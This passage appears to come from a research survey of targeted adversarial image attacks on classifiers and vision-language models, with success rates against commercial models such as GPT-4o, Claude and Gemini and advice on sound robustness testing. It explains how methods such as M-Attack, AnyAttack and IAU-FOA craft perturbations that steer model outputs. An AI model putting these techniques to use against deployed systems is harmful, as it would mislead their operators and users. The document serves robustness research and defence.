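In TDAA, the attacker doesn't know any of the victim's classes. Both download the same public encoder, and the victim trains a small classifier on top of it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes earlier attacks in this setting as untargeted. TDAA is targeted because its generator alters a picture so that its features resemble those of the threat image. If the match is close enough, any classifier built on the encoder should give the altered picture the same label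 as the threat image.

The main tests used ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The table gives TDAA's average success rates, in per cent.

| Generator's training pictures | Victim's task: CIFAR-10 | Victim's task: STL-10 | Victim's task: ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 93.35 | 60.83 |
| STL-10 | 99.31 | 94.79 | 88.63 |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43 | 95.43 | 97.74 |

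These rates are much higher than those of GAKer and CD-MTA on other datasets, but the task is easier because the attacker has the victim's actual encoder and only the small classifier on top is unknown. The baseline is also higher. When the victim gives every altered picture the target label, it is still right about 10% of the time, so about a tenth of the source images must already belong to the target class.

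The attack doesn't need the victim's labels, but it works better when the attacker's pictures come from the same dataset as the victim's task. When that task was ANIMALS10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals, training the generator on CIFAR-10 gave an average of 60.83%, with results from 21.20% to 98.25% depending on the encoder. Training it on ANIMALS10 raised the average to 97.74%.

"Targeted" has a weaker meaning here than in the ImageNet tests. An attack counts as successful when the altered picture gets the same label as the threat image, whatever that label is. One threat image showed a spider. The CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for spiders, so it had to assign the image to one of its ten classes, perhaps "frog". TDAA got the classifier to give altered pictures that same label 98.02% of the time. The attacker can choose the picture to imitate, but can't be sure which label it will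 produce without knowing the victim's classes.

TDAA succeeds less reliably when the victim uses a different encoder from the one the generator was trained against. A generator trained against the SimCLR encoder had an average success rate of about 81% on eight others, but only 19.59% on one of them. A generator trained against SwAV averaged about 56%, with a low of 3.61%. All of these encoders had the same architecture and had learned from the same pictures, so the test covers only differences in training method. The success rate falls less when the victim uses the same encoder but modifies it. After further training on STL-10, five of six encoders still gave average success rates above 99%, and the sixth gave 84.26%.

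## When the target can be any image or description

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in free text. Commercial examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Shown a photograph of a trout, such a model might correctly answer "a trout" or "a fish on a wooden board". It has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker has no target logit to raise and the experimenter has no 1/K baseline. The target can be anything the attacker can show in a picture or describe in words, and whether an attack counts as successful depends on how the experimenter compares the model's answer with the target.

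### What a "yes" shows

In 2024, Sun and colleagues dealt with the lack of a list by asking Qwen-VL and LLaVA about one class at a time, in three wordings. The table adds SU and GAKer to the results given earlier for unaltered images and C-GSP. It shows the percentage of "yes" answers for unseen target classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Images | Qwen-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.15 | 7.02 |
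| C-GSP | 12.50 | 13.85 |
| SU | 35.36 | 42.73 |
| GAKer | 52.60 | 56.45 |

The paper's text assigns GAKer's two figures to the wrong models. GAKer beats the C-GSP baseline by 40 to 43 points, which is strong evidence that the target image affects these models' outputs.

It is weaker evidence that they mistake one object for another. Sun and colleagues also asked about the source image's own class, and LLaVA still reported the original object in 76.59% of GAKer's images, compared with 56.45% for the target. These shares add up to 133%, so if both questions covered the same images, LLaVA reported both classes in at least 33% of them. For Qwen-VL, the minimum is about 19%.

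A classifier can't simply accept a suggested target, because its classes compete for first place. LLaVA processes pictures with an encoder from the CLIP family, yet CLIP itself, used as a classifier, classified only 4.36% of the images as GAKer's unseen target. On CLIP the target had to rank above 999 other classes, while LLaVA only had to accept it when a question suggested it. The low rate on CLIP isn't necessarily the weaker result, because it was 44 times the 0.10% reached by the baseline, C-GSP, while GAKer did only four times as well as C-GSP on LLaVA.

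The easier test also narrows the gap between known and unseen classes. GAKer's rate on unseen classes is 77% of its rate on known classes with LLaVA, but 22% with CLIP. The test may also change whether SU or GAKer does better. On CLIP, SU reached 6.90% for known classes and should do about as well on unseen ones, which would put it ahead of GAKer's 4.36%. On LLaVA, GAKer is ahead by almost 14 points. This may be because GAKer's training rewards perturbations that resemble the target on their own, and a faint second object may be enough for LLaVA to answer "yes".

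Asking the model about a third class, neither source nor target, would show how much of the increase comes from a general tendency to answer yes about perturbed images.

### Comparing two descriptions

Later tests usually have the victim model freely describe both the altered image and the unaltered target image. A language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.3 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5 in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

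*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to score two descriptions from 0.3 to 0.5 if they are "related but not highly similar", from 0.5 to 0.7 if they share a subject but differ in perspective or miss details, and 0.8 or higher only if they are highly related. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) also instructs its judge to ignore fine details. With a threshold of 0.3, an attack whose target is a trout on a plate could count as successful if the model described some other meal.

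Li and colleagues also use a keyword test. They label each target image with several words, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and a language model checks how many of them the victim's description matches. Matching one is easy, since two unrelated pictures may both show a child. AttackVLM, an older attack that hardly works on commercial models, gives a rough baseline. On GPT-4o, it matched at least one keyword for 7% to 9% of images but passed the 0.3 threshold for only 2%. *VALD* (2026), a paper on defences, measures the distance between sentence embeddings of the victim's description and the correct caption, without using a judge.

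### Embeddings as targets

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Any picture or phrase has an embedding, whether or not a dataset has a class for it. An attack can therefore minimise

L = 1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))

where E is the image encoder, x′ the altered image and x_t the target image. To aim at a caption instead, the attacker replaces E(x_t) with the caption's text embedding. This is the main term of GAKer's loss with a different encoder.

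The match can affect a language model's answer because many vision-language models process pictures with CLIP or a similar encoder, as Jia and colleagues point out. If the altered panda has the features of a trout, the language model will tend to write about a trout. But the attacker can't inspect a commercial model's encoder, so the attack still has to transfer between models. A vision-language model may also use features from many patches of the picture, and these may not match even when the two summary embeddings do.

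Pictures have worked better than captions as targets, a result Li and colleagues credit to AttackVLM. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The attacker describes the target in a sentence, a small language model turns the sentence into a vector, and a generator turns the vector into a perturbation. During training, the loss compares the altered image with a picture of the target.

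The larger version of DarkLLM succeeded on 67.7% of images with GPT-4o, 58.6% with GPT-5 mini and 60.6% with Gemini 3 Flash. On GPT-4o, the average similarity over all images, including failures, was only 0.28. No failure can score below zero, so the average score of the successes is at most

0.28 / 0.677 ≈ 0.41

By the scale above, a typical success is related to the target but not highly similar to it.

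### AnyAttack: a generator trained without labels

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that accepts any target image. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the target image into 512 numbers, and a decoder turns these into a perturbation. The decoder never receives the source image, so each target has one perturbation that the attacker can add to any source image.

During training, every picture in a batch serves as a target, and the training program adds its perturbation to other pictures from the same batch. With z_i for the embedding of target i and z′_i for the embedding of the image altered to match it, the loss is

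L_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z′_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z′_j / τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar images. This has the same form as cross-entropy, but the images in the batch take the place of the classes. The list changes at every step, so the decoder can't succeed by storing one pattern per class, as a generator with 200 fixed targets can.

Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, for 520,000 steps with 1,800 images each, or roughly 940 million target presentations. The collection is about 6,000 times as large as GAKer's set of 65,000 target images. They then fine-tuned the decoder on smaller datasets, with two more networks as surrogates. Versions that skipped the large-scale training did much worse.

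AnyAttack tested commercial models with 100 target images, asking each model whether a text about the target was highly, partially or not relevant to the altered picture. If "highly" and "partially" both count as success, AnyAttack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The baseline, AttackVLM, succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time, but counting "partially relevant" as success is generous. In a stricter test, a CLIP model other than the main surrogate ranked the captions of 1,000 pictures by how well they matched each altered image. It ranked a caption of the target first for 14.8% of the altered images and in the top ten for 48.0%.

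Other groups' results for AnyAttack vary widely. On GPT-4o, Li and colleagues measured a 42% success rate, while Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, measured about 6% with the same threshold. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested four published versions and got between 7% and 60%. The lowest and highest rates both came from versions fine-tuned on MSCOCO. The 7% version was trained only to bring each altered image close to its target, while the 60% version was also trained to keep it away from the other targets in the batch. A success rate for AnyAttack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

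The attacker also has limited control over the output's wording. *VisInject* (2026) notes that AnyAttack can target the content of an image but cannot encode a specific output phrase.

### M-Attack: matching crops of one image

M-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, runs a separate optimisation for each pair of source and target images. In each round, it takes a random crop of the altered image, enlarges it, and moves the crop's embedding closer to that of the target image or a crop of the target. It averages the similarity between the two embeddings over several CLIP encoders.

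With a budget of 16 and the 0.3 threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. Against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, its success rate was 94%. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives little protection because it happens in text, after the vision component has processed the picture.

Cropping the source image matters most. Without cropping, the altered image came closest to the target in the surrogates' embeddings but had the lowest success rate on the victims. As with the per-image attacks on classifiers, a nearly perfect match on the surrogate can mean that the perturbation fits that model too closely. Making many overlapping crops resemble the target also spreads the signal across the image, much as Zeng and colleagues' block method does.

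The 95% figure depends on how success is measured. The table gives M-Attack's results on GPT-4o by different criteria. The last two rows come from a separate test in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026).

| Criterion | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95 |
| At least one keyword | 82 |
| At least half the keywords | 54 |
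| All keywords | 13 |
| Similarity threshold 0.8 | 22.4 |
| Similarity threshold 0.9 | 6.4 |

M-Attack usually changes the subject of GPT-4o's description, but seldom reproduces the whole scene. The strictest criteria may be unfair, though, because even two descriptions of the same picture can differ. Researchers could find the rate a perfect attack would reach by having the victim model describe the unaltered target image twice and scoring the two descriptions against each other.

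M-Attack succeeds less often on newer GPT and Gemini models than on older ones, but not on newer Claude models. In the separate test with a threshold of 0.8, its success rate fell from 22.4% on GPT-4o to 2.1% on GPT-5.4, and from 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 to 5.7% on Gemini 3.1. It rose from 9.3% on Claude 4.6 to 13.2% on Claude 4.7. Newer attacks succeed more often than M-Attack on all three families. Jia and colleagues tested several attacks on 1,000 image pairs with the 0.5 threshold. Their own attack, IAU-FOA, also works on one pair at a time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

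| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| M-Attack | 28.5 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

IAU-FOA matches both the summary embedding and groups of patches. It pairs the groups by similarity rather than by position, so a trout on the left of one picture can match a trout on the right of another. It also varies the brightness and colour of the altered image during the optimisation. In a smaller test, dropping the patch matching lowered the average from 85.5% to 69.2%, and dropping the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%.

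In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7%, with 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The GPT models were the hardest of the three families to attack here, whereas Claude had been the hardest for M-Attack in 2025.

Close matches remain rare on recent models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that FRA-Attack, another per-image attack, reached 3.8% on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash at a threshold of 0.9. The rates were similar with extended reasoning, at 3.3%, 15.0% and 4.6%.

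### One perturbation for each target image

M-Attack's perturbations rarely work on images other than the one they were made for. When Lu and colleagues added them to other source images, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 91.2% to 3.4%. Their own attack, TarVRoM, builds one perturbation per target image, meant to work on any source image.

The attack optimises the perturbation on 20 source images at once. In each round, it compares the perturbed images with several crops of the target, including one around the area that the surrogate attends to most, and gives more weight to patches that already resemble part of the target. The optimisation starts from a perturbation that Lu and colleagues had already trained on many other targets.

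They tested each of 100 target images on 30 new source images, with the 0.3 threshold. The table shows success rates as percentages. "UAP" is a simpler universal attack that they adapted for comparison.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, moved to new sources | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| UAP | 38.0 | 36.8 | 8.7 |
| TarVRoM | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.9 |

On the 20 source images used in the optimisation, TarVRoM reached 85.5% on GPT-4o. With only two source images, the rate rose to 95.0% on those two but fell to 9.0% on new images. The 61.7% on new images also depends on the lenient threshold, since GPT-4o's descriptions matched all three keywords for only 9.9% of them.

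By "unseen", Lu and colleagues mean new source images here, and the attack has already optimised its perturbation for the target. The experiments with the prepared starting point come closer to testing new targets. After 50 rounds of optimisation, the success rate on GPT-4o was 54.7% with the prepared starting point and 25.0% without it. After 300 rounds, the rates were 61.7% and 52.0%. Lu and colleagues report that it also helps with targets left out of the preparation, so something learned from other targets carries over. This mainly saves time, because the attack still runs a new optimisation for each target.

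### New pictures of familiar concepts

M-Attack, IAU-FOA and TarVRoM run a new optimisation for each target, as per-image attacks on classifiers do. They have no set of known classes to go beyond, so they are not evidence of cross-class transfer. They need an encoder with useful features for the target, and CLIP's training on captioned web pictures covered nearly every common concept. The leakage objection to GAKer applies here on a larger scale, because the surrogate and victim models have probably all learned the target concepts.

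The question does arise for AnyAttack and DarkLLM, because they are generators. AnyAttack handles target pictures that it has never received, and it is hard to see how a decoder could do this by storing a separate pattern for each of 400 million training pictures. But the test pictures come from MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes with people, animals, food and vehicles. LAION-400M contains many pictures of the same things, and Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned AnyAttack on MSCOCO. The results therefore show transfer to new pictures of familiar concepts. This is weaker evidence of transfer to unseen classes than GAKer's test, which used 800 classes that its generator had never used as targets.

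DarkLLM did better on every victim in the comparison when it was trained on about a billion examples instead of about 30 million, which also suggests that the range of concepts covered in training matters. More examples could teach the generator a general rule for turning embeddings into perturbations, or they could leave fewer concepts that are unlike anything in its training.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing every picture of fish from AnyAttack's training data, keeping the same CLIP encoder, and using fish as targets. If the success rate hardly changed, the generator would have learned to reach a class it had never trained on. Repeating the test with an encoder that had also never trained on pictures of fish would show how much the result depends on CLIP. Training such an encoder takes a lot of compute. The experimenter could instead keep CLIP and target objects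 that first appeared after its training data was collected, provided the victim model is recent enough to recognise them.

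## What the success rates say about a model's vulnerability

GAKer's 41.69% success rate on unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as both surrogate and victim, understates the network's vulnerability. The per-image attack MIM almost always reaches its target on the same network, so nearly every image has a suitable perturbation, but GAKer fails to produce one for about 58% of images.

### What a failed attack leaves open

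A source image x is vulnerable for the target t if

F(x + δ) = t for at least one δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A successful attack finds such a δ, which proves that the model is vulnerable for this image and target. A failed attack rules out only the perturbations it tried. With a budget of 16, each of the 150,528 colour values can change by any whole number from −16 to 16, so there are up to 33 to the power of 150,528 perturbations. A per-image attack tries about 300 of them. A success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images. A second attack can raise this bound but not lower it, provided the tester counts an image as vulnerable when either attack succeeds.

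An attack's success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and the bound can be very loose. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 4 and counted any wrong answer as a success. They used only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. Seven transfer attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 0.4% to 2.2% of the images. PGD, a per-image attack that takes repeated gradient steps from a random starting point, succeeded on 32.2% when it could use the victim's gradients. A tester with only the transfer results would have underestimated the vulnerability by a factor of at least 14. Access to the victim doesn't guarantee a tight bound, since P2FA, an attack designed to transfer, succeeded on only 2.0% with the same access.

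The choice of surrogate can matter just as much. With a budget of 16, PGD fooled an ordinary vision transformer on 3.0% of images when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and on 71.4% when it was an adversarially trained Swin. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates this effect using a game in which the attacker chooses both the attack and the surrogate. Allowing defended surrogates multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 2.15 on ImageNet and 3.73 on CIFAR-10.

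Strong attacks on the victim model give a better lower bound on its vulnerability. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) points to AutoAttack, which runs several attacks on the same model, and to RobustBench, a public benchmark that uses AutoAttack to compare defended models. One of AutoAttack's attacks uses no gradients, so it can succeed against a defence that only makes the gradients useless.

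An upper bound requires a proof, usually called a certificate. Let m be the correct class's lead over the target, measured in logits. Suppose an analysis of the network proves that changing every pixel value by at most 1 can never reduce this lead by more than L. A perturbation within the budget then can't reduce it by more than Lε, so no attack can reach the target if

m > Lε

With L = 0.2 and ε = 16, a lead of 5 is safe because the largest possible reduction is 3.2. A lead of 3 remains undecided. If an attack succeeds on a share A of the images and the tester can certify a share C, then

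A ≤ vulnerable share ≤ 1 − C

Given PGD's 32.2% success rate and a hypothetical certified share of 20%, the vulnerable share would lie between 32% and 80%. Failed attacks, by GAKer or any other method, cannot lower the upper limit.

### Testing every target class

Sun and colleagues recommend GAKer for assessing networks because it can find weaknesses in a wider range of classes. This is an advantage over testing eight or ten targets. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every class has a rate of 5%, or that 50 of 1,000 classes have a rate of 100% and the rest have a rate of 0%. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the target would pick one of the 50.

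Some pairs of classes matter more than others. In a mushroom classifier, the dangerous error is labeling a poisonous species as an edible one, and a developer can learn little about that error from the average success rate over all other pairs. Testing every target can also reveal pairs that the classifier barely separates, such as two similar dog breeds.

A generator's success rate for a class depends on both the classifier's weaknesses and the generator's own. GAKer's rates on ResNet-50 vary widely between unseen classes, but MIM's results suggest that almost all classes are easy to reach on that network with a suitable attack. A low rate for one class probably reflects GAKer's difficulty with that target, so the developer shouldn't treat the class as safe. A high rate does show a weakness in the classifier, because those attacks succeeded.

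Chance also produces apparent weak spots. Suppose the true success rate is 40% for all 800 classes and the tester uses 50 source images for each. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Among 800 classes, the highest measured rate would then be about 62%, although no class is weaker than any other. The tester can avoid this mistake by repeating the test for the most extreme classes with new source images.

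### SU compared with generators

SU needs no training on its targets, so its results for the known classes can be compared with the generators' results for unseen ones. The table gives average targeted success rates, in per cent, on the same six models for each surrogate. The CD-MTA results come from Gonçalves and colleagues, and the rest come from Sun and colleagues.

| Attack and targets | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From VGG-19 |
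|---|---|---|---|
| SU, the 200 known classes | 47.5 | 36.1 | 13.1 |
| CD-MTA, unseen classes | 26.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| GAKer, unseen classes | 14.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| GAKer, known classes | 58.8 | 49.7 | 17.9 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SU's success rate is 26 points higher than CD-MTA's on ResNet-152 and 42 points higher on VGG-19, and CD-MTA is slightly ahead only on ViT. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, CD-MTA is ahead instead, reaching 30.32% on ResNet-152 compared with SU's 14.29%. GAKer's average on its known classes is higher than SU's with all three surrogates, so generators do worse than SU mainly when they have not trained on the target.

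The 200 known classes differ strongly from one another, which may make them easier to hit and so favour SU, but the effect seems small. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced SU and tested it on 1,000 images, using the target labels that come with that dataset. With ResNet-50 as the source model, SU's success rate was 75.5% on DenseNet-121 and 11.6% on Inception-v3. Sun and colleagues got 81.15% and 14.95% for the same pairs of models.

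Per-image attacks are also easy to combine. Wei and colleagues added SU to ODI, which pastes the altered image onto a random 3D object before computing each gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the combination reached success rates of 92.8% on DenseNet-121, 91.7% on VGG-16 and 72.0% on Inception-v3, compared with 7.04% for CD-MTA on Inception-v3 from the same surrogate.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is less favourable to SU, which has a lower average than all three targeted generators. But a per-image attack, L2T, also leads in this benchmark. It does better than the best generator, M3D, on all four vision transformers, for example by 84.3% to 60.5% on Swin, though M3D is ahead on VGG-16. The benchmark doesn't include GAKer or CD-MTA, and it doesn't separate known from unseen classes.

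A tester who wants the highest lower bound on a model's vulnerability should therefore start with several strong per-image attacks. Generators are also useful because they may succeed on images where those attacks fail, and because some tests are too large for per-image attacks.

### When training pays off

Wei and colleagues report 2.3 seconds per adversarial example for SU with 300 rounds. CD-MTA trains in about 72.5 hours, and its time per image afterwards is negligible in comparison. The two methods take equally long at

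72.5 × 3,600 / 2.3 ≈ 113,000 images

For GAKer, which trains for 205 hours, the number is about 321,000. These figures are rough because they rise with the speed of the card used for SU.

Whether a test needs that many images depends on its purpose. The next table assumes a success rate near 40%, a 95% confidence interval, and 10 milliseconds per pass through CD-MTA's generator.

| Purpose of the test | Images | SU | CD-MTA, including training |
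|---|---|---|---|
| One average, accurate to 1 point | 9,200 | 6 hours | 73 hours |
| A rate for each of 800 classes, accurate to 5 points | 295,000 | 189 hours | 73 hours |
| One image for every pair of 1,000 classes | 999,000 | 638 hours | 75 hours |

SU takes much less time than CD-MTA to estimate a single average success rate. CD-MTA's generator saves time when the developer wants a figure for every class or every pair. Adding surrogates favours SU, because CD-MTA has to train another generator for each one. With five surrogates, a single average would take about 29 hours with SU and more than 360 with CD-MTA.

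SU can also save time by stopping early. Its success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with the logit loss was 23.8% after 20 rounds, 63.9% after 100 and 75.5% after 300. Stopping at 100 saves two thirds of the time and raises the break-even point with CD-MTA to about 340,000 images, but in this case it lowers the success rate by 11.6 points.

A faster attack can't make up for a lower success rate on the images that matter. A sensible procedure is to survey all classes with the generator, then run several per-image attacks on the pairs where a mistake would do harm and on a sample of the classes that seemed safe. An attacker who wants to alter live video may prefer a generator, because each frame allows only a few hundredths of a second and SU takes 2.3 seconds.

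### Defended models

"Robust" can refer to several kinds of training, and success rates differ greatly between them. Gonçalves and colleagues attacked six versions of ResNet-50, using the 800 unseen classes as targets. The table gives the targeted success rates as percentages.

| Victim's training | GAKer from ResNet-50 | CD-MTA from ResNet-50 | CD-MTA from DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised pictures only | 4.84 | 14.18 | 21.91 |
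| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 27.44 | 29.15 | 35.51 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures, then fine-tuning | 30.88 | 33.12 | 33.91 |
| Mixtures of altered copies (AugMix) | 18.18 | 29.96 | 29.78 |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit | 0.11 | 8.27 | 13.72 |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The first four methods prepare a network for unusual pictures rather than for attacks. Stylised training pictures, for instance, have the texture of a painting, so the network learns to rely more on shapes. CD-MTA still has success rates of 13% to 36% on these models, except on the one trained only on stylised pictures, where its rates are 7% to 22%. These ranges include the results with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

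Adversarial training makes a much larger difference, and the type of limit matters. An L2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of all squared changes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 everywhere has an L2 size of

(16 / 255) × √150,528 ≈ 24

L2 limits in adversarial training are often 5 or less, so this attack can change an image far more than the network was trained to withstand. CD-MTA succeeds 3% to 14% of the time on the model trained with an L2 limit. On the model trained with a per-pixel limit, it succeeds 0.15% to 0.56% of the time, little more than the 0.1% expected without steering. GAKer stays close to 0.1% on both models.

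Chen and colleagues report much higher success rates for Dual-Flow, which averages 62.28% on six "robust" models with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 66.94% with ResNet-152. Four of the six are of the types in the first four rows of the table. The other two did undergo adversarial training, but with older methods that rely on single-step attacks or on examples from other networks. None of the six is comparable to the two hardest models that Gonçalves and colleagues attacked. Dual-Flow had also trained on all eight of its target classes. Its averages are evidence that it transfers well to these six models, but they don't show how it would do against models with strong adversarial training.

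The older kind of adversarial training sometimes gives no protection. Sun and colleagues tested GAKer on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and its success rates were 35.68% for known classes and 5.95% for unseen ones, slightly higher than on the ordinary Inception-v3. On three other models, trained on adversarial examples from other networks, GAKer's success rates for unseen classes were between 3.21% and 4.10%.

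The benchmark by Wang and colleagues adds defences that process the image. HGD removes perturbations with a denoising network. NRP and DiffPure clean, or "purify", the image before it reaches the classifier, and DiffPure does this with a diffusion model. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent, with known targets. "Everywhere" is the block method of Zeng and colleagues.

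| Attack | VGG-16, no defence | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 80.5 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| M3D | 89.2 | 80.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

HGD hardly helps, while the other four defences stop nearly all of these attacks. The benchmark uses 1,000 images, so 0.2% is two images, which is too few to rank one attack above another.

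The benchmark's row for an attack called OPS looks wrong. OPS has a targeted success rate of only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16 but 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, and its rates on the other defences are similarly high. Untargeted attacks usually succeed between 39% and 50% of the time on that adversarially trained model, so the OPS figures for defended models may count every wrong answer rather than only hits on the target.

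The low rates for DiffPure also depend on the surrogate, which had no defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead computed gradients through another diffusion-based purifier. Their attack fooled eight purifiers, including DiffPure, on an average of 80.4% of images with a budget of only 4. This test was easier because any wrong answer counted and the surrogate and victim used the same classifier behind the purifier. Even so, the result shows that purifiers are not safe just because L2T and M3D fail against them.

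Wang, Zheng and colleagues also suggest dividing the transfer rate by the rate of a white-box attack on the same victim. With PGD, 8.4% of the untargeted examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer. The white-box rate on that transformer was 42.0%, so the ratio is 20%. When an ordinary ResNet-50 was the surrogate and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the victim, the transfer rate was 0.4% and the white-box rate was 32.2%, a ratio of about 1%. The ratio helps to distinguish a victim that is hard to attack from a surrogate that is poorly chosen. It isn't a measure of security, because the white-box rate is itself only a lower bound on the victim's vulnerability.

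### What a sound test reports

A report of success rates should identify each victim model's architecture, exact weights and kind of defence and, for adversarial training, the type and size of the perturbation limit. Wang and colleagues point out that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights were trained with stronger image alterations and are harder to attack, so two groups that both list "ResNet-152" may have tested different models.

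Cox and Bunzel argue that a tester can't cover every surrogate an attacker might use, and recommend using more than two, including at least one similar to the victim and one dissimilar. They measure similarity by CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two networks' features are across the same set of images, and suggest at least 0.55 for the similar surrogate and at most 0.35 for the dissimilar one. Convolutional networks mostly score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, so few pairs would meet either condition. Cox and Bunzel ran no attacks to check whether choosing surrogates this way finds more weaknesses. The results for defended victims suggest varying the surrogates' training as well as their architecture, and including at least one surrogate with the same kind of defence as the victim. For unseen classes, the test report should also state whether the surrogate had learned the target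 classes, because of the leakage problem.

A success rate measured at a single perturbation budget can be misleading. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the best of seven attacks had an average targeted success rate of 11.7% on three newer architectures with a budget of 16, and 0.3% with a budget of 4. The other six reached at most 1.6% with the larger budget. These rates probably understate what an attacker could do, because the listed settings allow only 10 rounds for targeted attacks on classifiers, and such attacks often need hundreds. A useful report gives success rates for several budgets, along with the number of rounds and the computing time. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the altered images in a normal format such as PNG or JPEG before testing them. Otherwise, a program may give the victim model fractional pixel values that an image file would round.

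They also advise comparing attacks mainly within the same category, for example generators with other generators. This helps researchers find out which change to a method improved it. A developer who wants to know how vulnerable a model is needs to compare attacks across categories, since an attacker can use whichever method works best.

Every targeted success rate should be compared with the rate on unaltered images and the rate expected from random answers. Untargeted rates need even more care because they count any error as a success. In the benchmark, I-FGSM, a very basic attack, succeeds on 39.7% of images against the adversarially trained model, and the much stronger L2T on 48.6%. Most of these errors probably occur without any attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues exclude such errors by testing only images that the victim classifies correctly.

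For attacks on unseen classes, the report should list the known and unseen classes and explain how the tester chose the target images. Sun and colleagues pick one of ten clear photographs at random for each unseen class, whereas an attacker might try all ten. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would work with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The real gain would be smaller, because an attack that fails with one picture of a class is more likely to fail with the others. An attacker who can't query the victim also wouldn't know which of the ten images had worked. Reporting both the rate for one random picture and the rate for the best of ten would cover attackers with and without query access.

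The same report should give the success rate for each class, or at least the median, the share of classes above 50% and the rates for the weakest classes, with the number of source images used to calculate each figure. Repeated runs matter too. Wei and colleagues ran each of their main experiments three times, which takes little extra work for a per-image attack. Repeating a generator experiment means training the network again, so published generator results often come from a single run.
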